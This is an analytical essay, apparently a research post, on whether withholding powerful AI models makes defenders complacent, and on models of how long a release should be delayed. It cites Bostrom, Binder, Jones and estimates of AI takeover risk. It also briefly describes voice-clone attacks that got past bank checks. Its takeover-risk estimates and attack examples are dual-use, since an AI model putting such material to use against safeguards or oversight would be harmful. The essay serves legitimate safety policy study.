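Restricting an AI model could make companies complacent. A water company, for example, might connect more of its pumps to the internet because it believed that attackers would not get the strongest tools. It would then have more to lose when the restriction ended than when it began. Nobody has measured whether companies do this. If they do, that would be stronger evidence that delay causes harm than slow repairs would be, because it is one of the few ways delay can raise total risk above what it would have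 been otherwise.

Surviving a danger by luck can also make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, but some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and some that it escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one.

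In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive more often. They estimated the same chance of failure as the other participants but felt less worried.

The effect depends on how people interpret the escape. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) asked people how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. People who read that earlier storms had left their home untouched were less willing to leave or take precautions. The effect reversed when they also read about signs of how close the disaster had come, such as a tree that had crushed a neighbour's car. Most of these choices were about imagined situations, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

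If developers warn that a model is dangerous, withhold it for six months and then release it without a disaster, people may conclude that the model was never dangerous. But defenders may have used the delay to repair weaknesses, or attackers may not yet have learned to use the model. Anyone who wants people to take the next warning seriously needs to publish what defenders repaired and which attacks nearly succeeded.

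### Panic and neglect

Governments have long been warned about pandemics but have repeatedly stopped acting on the warnings. Countries spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back when it ends, a pattern that a working group set up by the World Bank named in the title of its 2017 report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. The group estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for about $0.50 to $1.50 per person a year, so cost alone can hardly explain the neglect.

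The United States had followed this pattern since the anthrax attacks of 2001. Federal grants to help states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to about $675 million by 2020, before adjusting for inflation. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government handed out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile and did not replace most of them. The stockpile held about 12 million when Covid-19 arrived.

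After Covid-19, governments founded the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank. The World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had estimated that poorer countries needed an additional $10.5 billion a year from abroad, and donors gave the fund about $2 billion in its first two years. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimates that total international aid for health fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to $39 billion in 2025. In August 2025 the US government began ending 22 vaccine projects that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest Covid vaccines, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

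Some of this fall was inevitable, since there was no need to keep buying a billion Covid vaccines every year. Political hostility to vaccines and foreign aid, which is different from forgetting, also played a part. But fading attention better explains the smaller grants and unreplaced masks of the 2010s, which came before that hostility.

Voters are one reason governments neglect preparation. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. China's slow vaccination of older people before it reopened in 2022 suggests that elections are not the only cause.

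### A hurricane rehearsed and a date that could not move

Even a precise warning may not lead to adequate preparation. In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for an exercise funded by FEMA, the US disaster agency. Over eight days they planned for an imaginary Hurricane Pam that pushed water over the levees of New Orleans, destroyed more than half a million buildings and killed about 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

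Officials had not finished their hurricane plan when Katrina struck in August 2005. A US Senate committee reported in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006) that FEMA had postponed follow-up work for lack of money. In April 2005 Louisiana had made its transport department responsible for moving people who could not leave by themselves, but the department had made no arrangements to do so. Many of the people who stayed in New Orleans had no car.

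The evacuation plan did improve. In September 2004 Hurricane Ivan approached New Orleans and then turned away, but families who evacuated were stuck in traffic for many hours. Louisiana then redesigned how it would send cars out of the city on both sides of the motorways, and more than a million people left the area before Katrina. Officials fixed the problem they had just seen but left the plan for the imagined flood, which was the more serious danger, unfinished. It is hard to say how much of that was due to complacency, because they had little more than a year and FEMA was short of money.

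The repairs before the year 2000 are the best-known case of people acting on a warning. Many computers stored years as two digits, so engineers feared that programs would mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide, including about $100 billion in the United States, finding and rewriting the affected code. The share of the US government's most important systems that were ready rose from about a fifth in mid-1997 to more than nine-tenths by spring 1999. When 2000 began, there were only scattered failures.

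People still disagree about whether the Y2K effort was necessary. The economist John Quiggin, in *The Y2K Scare* (2005), pointed out that countries and small firms that had done little also had few problems, and argued that repairing systems after they failed would often have been cheaper. Defenders reply that the less prepared countries depended less on computers and used software that foreign companies had already repaired. The British computer scientist Martyn Thomas has pointed to failures that received little attention. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, a date error led staff to wrongly tell more than 150 pregnant women that they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

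The Y2K repair effort probably prevented serious failures in banks and telephone networks, though much of the money probably went to systems that would have caused only minor trouble. For complacency, it matters less whether every dollar was well spent than that the work finished on time. Unlike most deadlines, this one was public and nobody could postpone it.

### Two models OpenAI held back

OpenAI has twice publicly withheld a model to give society time to prepare. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

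OpenAI and its partners made good use of the nine months. A team at Cornell University tested how credible readers found the model's articles, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute studied whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, which it considered too low for a platform to rely on the detector alone. It also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse. In August, before the full release, two recent graduates trained and published a model of the same size using about $50,000 of computing.

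Almost all of this was research by people who were already interested. Social media companies, schools and newspapers did little that can be traced to the delay, and a sudden release in February would probably not have moved them either, since the model did so little harm. GPT-2 therefore provides little evidence about complacency. But it looked like a lucky escape, because no visible damage followed the loud warning, and that makes a later warning easier to dismiss.

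Voice Engine is a better test because OpenAI gave defenders specific advice. In March 2024 the company announced that the model could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, and that it would not release the model widely for the time being. It advised institutions to phase out voice recognition for access to bank accounts, teach the public about cloned voices, and develop ways to trace a recording's origin.

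Some banks kept using voice authentication. In November 2024 a BBC journalist got past the voice checks at two British banks, Santander and Halifax, with a cloned copy of her own voice. In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers, which he called crazy.

The banks were slow to drop voice checks both before and after OpenAI's announcement, so its decision to withhold a voice-cloning tool doesn't explain their slowness. Other companies already sold voice cloning, and in February 2023, a year before OpenAI's advice, a journalist used one of their products to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. The banks may have kept voice checks because they were convenient and the banks had seen few losses from them. By the test described earlier, this looks like ordinary slowness, or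 a failure to believe in the danger at all.

### When a restriction raised the alarm

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in 2026 seems to have made people more worried instead of less. On 22 June, eleven weeks after the announcement, the cybersecurity chiefs of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected AI to transform cyberattacks and wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They asked company boards to install updates faster, replace unsupported systems and rehearse their response to a break-in, and admitted that none of this advice was new.

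In June CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, went beyond advice and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws, partly because hackers use AI, according to iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*. A 2021 order had usually given them two weeks. The statement doesn't mention Mythos Preview, and attackers' use of AI was a reason to act anyway, so the restricted release was probably only one cause of the alarm.

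Alarm did not always lead to action either. Two months later, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) described security leaders at large companies who had bigger budgets but were stuck because they had so many decisions to make. Greenberg's *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk* reported that the security company CybaVerse questioned 141 professionals at a London trade fair in June. ITPro adds that 86 percent expected models like Mythos to help hackers find and exploit flaws faster, and more than two-thirds said their employer lacked the money for the extra work. CybaVerse sells security services, and people at a trade fair are not a random sample, but their answers don't sound complacent.

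Rising budgets are also weak evidence of urgency. The consultancy BCG surveyed 302 security leaders in March 2026, before Anthropic's announcement, and found that over 80 percent were still increasing their spending into 2027. The leaders already expected AI to push up spending for another year or two.

The backlog of unrepaired vulnerabilities among defenders who took part in Project Glasswing also looks more like overload than neglect. Complacency is most likely among people the warnings never reached. A small clinic that hears only that access to a dangerous model is restricted may well become less careful, and a survey of security professionals would not include it.

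The alarm was also limited to software flaws, which Mythos Preview had brought to attention. Nobody has seen a comparable demonstration in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with the dangers they happen to notice, and fear that the government will let months pass before it starts on the slower biological defences.

### Keeping defenders at work during a delay

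If urgency makes people work faster, developers and governments can try to create it during a delay. Announcing an end date is the method with the most evidence behind it, from Project Zero's reports and the year-2000 repairs. Both dates were credible because Google extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases and the year-2000 deadline was fixed.

A developer that holds back an AI model can't easily push defenders to prepare by promising to release it on a fixed day, because the model might turn out to be too dangerous to publish. It can more safely announce when defenders should expect attackers to have something similar, as Anthropic did in June 2026 with its forecast of 6 to 12 months. But a hospital that ignores such a forecast suffers nothing when it comes true unless a criminal attacks that hospital. Regulators could attach consequences by requiring hospitals and utilities to replace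 unsupported systems by the earliest date in the forecast, much as CISA sets a three-day limit for federal agencies.

Deadlines are also hard to tighten, so a delay that starts with a generous deadline may keep it. In 2021 Willis expected Project Zero to move to 84 days for repairs and 28 for installation the following year, and hoped to shorten both further. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* still allowed 90 and 30 days in 2026.

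Published milestones let outsiders see who is falling behind. During the year-2000 repairs, the congressman Stephen Horn publicly graded federal agencies on their progress, and the share of their systems that had been repaired rose sharply. The agencies also faced a fixed deadline, so nobody can say how much the grades contributed. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company received the report, which product is affected and when the 90-day deadline expires. Willis (2025) described this as an addition to the existing deadline, so even a good result would not show that milestones work without one. Anthropic's dashboard tracks repairs but sets no targets for them.

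Funding tied to the delay would help defenders who are slow because they lack money, but would do little for those who have money and choose not to spend it. Governments often pay too late. The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which opened in 2017, was designed to pay poor countries once an outbreak had met certain thresholds. It paid out about $196 million for Covid-19 in spring 2020, after the virus had spread around the world. A fund for a withheld model would have to pay during the delay, for example by having the developer contribute a set amount for every month it restricts access. This would also make an open-ended delay expensive for the developer. OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy for defenders comes closest, although it isn't linked to the length of any restriction. There is no result yet to compare it with.

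A visible demonstration can get a weakness fixed quickly when one company controls the repair. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler published Firesheep, a browser add-on that let anyone on the same open wireless network take over other people's Facebook or Twitter sessions. The weakness had been known for years. Facebook offered encrypted connections for the whole site three months after Firesheep's release, and Twitter followed in March 2011. Both may have been planning the change already, but Firesheep made it hard to put off. The voice demonstrations at British banks were just as vivid but seem to have achieved less.

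Butler also gave the attack to everybody. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that when working exploit code appears before a patch, attackers gain an average advantage of 47 days. Kenna sells tools for managing flaws, and its researchers acknowledge that published code may partly make attacks easier to detect rather than more common. A developer with a withheld model can avoid most of this harm by demonstrating an attack privately to the organisation that has to make the repair. But a private demonstration creates no pressure from customers or voters, because they never see it. In biology, a convincing public demonstration could itself cause the harm that the delay was meant to prevent, so governments have to act on forecasts and test results, which have moved people less than visible disasters.

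## How long to wait before delay costs more than it saves

Even when defenders work hard throughout a delay, waiting longer eventually does more harm than good. While a developer withholds a model, nobody outside the company can use it to repair software or develop drugs, and people die of things it might have prevented. Other dangers, such as war or a new pandemic, also continue. These harms and risks add up as the delay goes on, while each extra month usually brings less benefit because less danger remains to be removed.

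### A stopping rule

Suppose that releasing a capability carries a one-off probability P of catastrophe. Preparation reduces P at rate k, so after t years it has fallen from P₀ to P₀·e^(−kt). Until the release, people also face a background hazard m, from dangers that the capability would end. P is a transition risk and m is a state risk. The chance of surviving both is

e^(−mt) · (1 − P₀·e^(−kt))

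The first factor is the chance of reaching the release date unharmed, and the second is the chance of getting through the release. Waiting a little longer shrinks the first factor at rate m and raises the second at rate kP/(1 − P). Survival is greatest when these rates are equal, which happens when

P = m/(m + k)

A developer should wait while P is above this threshold and release when P falls to it. Binder used this condition in a 2021 model of when to build superintelligence, which assumes that a system that shares human goals ends all other existential danger and one that does not ends humanity.

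If P starts at 20 percent, k is 0.5 a year and m is 0.01 a year, the threshold is about 2 percent, and P reaches it after 4.6 years. Releasing at once gives an 80 percent chance of survival, waiting one year gives 87 percent, and waiting 4.6 years gives 93.6 percent. Waiting ten years gives only 90.4 percent, less than waiting three years.

The best wait is longest when preparation is fairly slow:

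| Rate k at which the risk falls (a year) | Release when P reaches | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Already low enough | None |
| 0.05 | 16.7% | 3.6 years |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 7.9 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.8 years |
| 5 | 0.2% | 11 months |

When preparation is very fast, the danger soon passes and further delay has little benefit. When preparation is slow, with k below 0.04, a year of delay increases background risk by more than it reduces the risk from release. If defenders start work only on the day of release, k is zero during the delay, so waiting makes survival less likely.

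The rule accounts only for the next step, so it can give the wrong answer if preparation speeds up later. For example, slow progress this year doesn't justify release if researchers are about to get much better tools.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) does a similar calculation for the lives of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing if its launch goes well. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die before the operation.

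In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, so the background hazard is 2.5 percent a year. After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. On these assumptions, launching at once gives people longer lives on average than never launching if the chance of failure is below 97 percent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

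Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. These are some of his results:

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

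The best waiting time differs from person to person. With a starting risk of 20 percent that halves every year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eight months for someone with ten years left to live and about three years for someone with sixty. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best waiting time, since they are more likely to be old, ill or poor.

More elaborate versions of the model assume that people value the near future more, that life after the launch is twice as good, and that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. With a 50 percent starting risk and safety work that removes 1 percent of it a year, the best wait is 4.4 years. Launching then would still have a 47.9 percent chance of killing everyone.

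Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system that could become superintelligent exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In his examples, this research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent a year for the next year, then slows down. If such a system is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. When he also lets people choose how fast to develop the system, many of the best plans are to build it sooner and then pause.

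He also adds safety tests to the model, which changes the best plan from a fixed launch date to launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Waiting then has option value, because developers can learn from more tests before they decide.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, and a strict international ban could become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading company using some of its own lead to work on safety, because that pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes any such lead is only a few months.

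### Whose survival counts

Bostrom leaves out future generations and says his paper does not support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that this disclaimer lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers may take literally. He also complains that the paper mostly counts how long and how well people live and ignores much of what they care about. Many people would refuse a large risk of human extinction even in exchange for a thousand years of life. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

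Commenters on the forum LessWrong raised other problems with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One argued that its ethical assumption settles the answer in advance, because gambling on AI is bound to look good if only the present generation counts and nothing else can save it. Bostrom replied that he would not necessarily endorse the assumption, but that it is useful to work out what follows from one moral view at a time. Another commenter said a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few people used AI to rule everyone else forever. A third noted that the paper doesn't estimate the chance that medicine will greatly extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that such progress would make a longer wait worthwhile.

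The stopping rule shows why counting future generations lengthens the wait. For people alive today, the background hazard is their own chance of dying, about 2.5 percent a year. Humanity as a whole survives ordinary deaths, so its background hazard is the chance of extinction from other causes, perhaps 0.1 percent a year. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best waits are:

| What counts as the background hazard | m (a year) | Best wait if k = 0.1 | Best wait if k = 0.5 |
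|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a person alive today | 0.025 | None | 2.9 years |
| Extinction of humanity | 0.001 | 30 years | 9.2 years |

Bostrom's model also treats a 20 percent chance that everyone dies much like the certain death of one person in five, since a given individual is equally likely to die in either case. Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to consider the risk of everyone dying much worse. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if they lowered existential risk. But if extinction from other causes were much more likely than 0.1 percent a year, future generations would also benefit from a shorter wait.

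Binder and Bostrom each model when to launch an AI system, while Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), models when to switch one off. According to Bostrom's summary, Jones's planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the risk is 1 percent a year, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI gives them 10 percent more to consume, but they lose an expected 1 percent of their future, which is worth 6 percent of their consumption. The planner should keep running the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

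How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 33 percent. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, and the chance is 4 percent. Bostrom reports that Jones's answer is just as sensitive to this assumption, and that the planner accepts much more risk if the AI also helps people live longer.

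### Several releases and impatient rivals

Most attacks on software cause losses that people can recover from, so for a cyber model the rule works better when stated in money. Let L be the extra damage attackers would do if the developer released the model now, and b the benefit people forgo each month without it. If preparation reduces L by a fraction k each month, the developer should release the model once k·L, the damage avoided by waiting another month, has fallen to b.

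Suppose that L starts at $6 billion and halves every six months, and that b is $300 million a month. At first, waiting prevents about $690 million of damage a month, which is more than it costs. After about seven months, L has fallen to $2.6 billion, further waiting would cost more than it saves, and the developer should release. If L halves every month instead, the best wait is under four months. If it halves only every 21 months, as the repair figures on Anthropic's dashboard suggest for open-source software, waiting costs more than it saves from the first day.

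A developer can apply the rule to each group of users separately. Browser makers may gain a great deal from a model and are unlikely to misuse it, so they should get it at once. Anonymous users gain less per person and include criminals, so they should wait longer.

Companies also release models one after another. If the next model is ready after four months, the first is still being withheld, and defenders have to prepare for both. If they divide their time equally, the danger from each halves every twelve months instead of every six, the best wait for each drops to two and a half months, and the delay prevents less damage. Defenders lose less if repairs for the first model also protect against the second.

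A rival that is certain to release an equivalent model sooner shortens the useful wait, but one that only might do so has less effect on when to stop waiting. As long as the rival's release would do no more damage than the developer's own, the developer can keep the same threshold but should expect to gain less from waiting.

The threshold is lower if some defenders would still lack the tool when the rival's release happens. Suppose such a release has a 10 percent chance of happening each month and would cause $2 billion of additional damage. That adds $200 million to the expected monthly cost of waiting, and the best wait falls from seven months to about three.

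A rival that would bear only a third of the damage, like the publisher in the option-value example, would release the model on the first day. Any cautious developer with the same capability would then have gained nothing by waiting.

Binder's model gives a similar result for governments. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year, while humanity's annual chance of extinction is 0.1 percent. If safety work reduces the risk of superintelligence at a rate of 0.1 a year, the government would launch once that risk fell to 9 percent, but humanity would do best to wait until it reached 1 percent. A new safety method that lowered the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent would therefore lead the government to launch too early. Publishing the method could make a catastrophe more likely if the government would otherwise have waited.

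### What can be measured

Some of the numbers in these calculations are well known, such as how many people die each year and of what causes. Researchers have also measured how quickly software makers fix flaws and how far open-weight models lag behind on cyber abilities, although both change from month to month. The benefit people forgo while a model is withheld is harder to estimate, because it depends on what they would have done with the model.

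Even the starting risk of losing control over AI is a judgment. The AI Futures Project puts it at 75 percent for full-speed development. Gan cites a forecasting group that gave 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. These figures describe different things, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that an estimate for full-speed development should be higher than one that allows for all possible futures.

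The estimate of how fast safety research reduces risk is also a judgment. Gan assumes that a year of research removes about 64 percent of the remaining risk. That rate comes from the AI Futures Project's view that outside safety reviews, with the delays they cause, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

If safety research reduces risk at this rate, uncertainty about the starting risk matters less. Bostrom's simplest formula gives a best wait of nine months for a starting risk of 5 percent and 3.4 years for 75 percent, so the wait is less than five times as long for a risk 15 times as high. But if safety research removes only 10 percent of the risk each year, the best wait is zero for a starting risk of 5 percent and 13 years for 75 percent. Better evidence about how quickly safety research reduces risk would therefore narrow the range of best waits more than another survey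 about the starting risk.

### When to spend a limited delay

A company with a four-month lead can usefully delay for only four months, so the timing matters. *Slowing AI*, a post about the period shortly before dangerous models appear, points out that a lead used now is not available later, and gives several reasons to save it. Near the end of that period, researchers will know what the dangerous systems look like and will have stronger models to help them. Governments will probably be watching more closely. A company also can't apply demanding safety measures to a dangerous model until that model exists.

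The same post argues that a law slowing everybody down doesn't use up later opportunities in this way, and may make similar laws more likely. But a temporary ban on the largest training runs uses up the leaders' lead by letting smaller developers catch up.

The case for pausing early is that safety knowledge protects every model built afterwards. In Gan's scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. On his figures, a month's pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.11, since it adds almost no state risk while the models are still weak. A month's pause with three months of full-speed development left lowers it by only about 0.035, because the world spends the extra month with a much more dangerous model. The two pauses would be equally valuable if safety research were about twice as productive at the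 later date.

Gan leaves open how much more productive later research is, and points out that knowledge gained early may also lose some of its value by the time stronger models arrive. In Bostrom's examples, research lowers risk more than ten times as fast once the system exists, which would strongly favour pausing later. Nobody has measured this difference in productivity, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about when to pause.

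For software attacks, the best time to delay is easier to identify. Delay is worth most once the dangerous model exists and selected defenders are using it, but attackers have nothing similar. Before that, defenders don't know which flaws the model will find. Suppose a company with a four-month lead uses two months of it to pause work on a harmless model. If defenders later halve the number of flaws every month, 25 percent remain when the lead ends, compared with about 6 percent if the company had saved all four months. But saving the lead for a later model is risky, because a rival's breakthrough could erase it before the company uses it.
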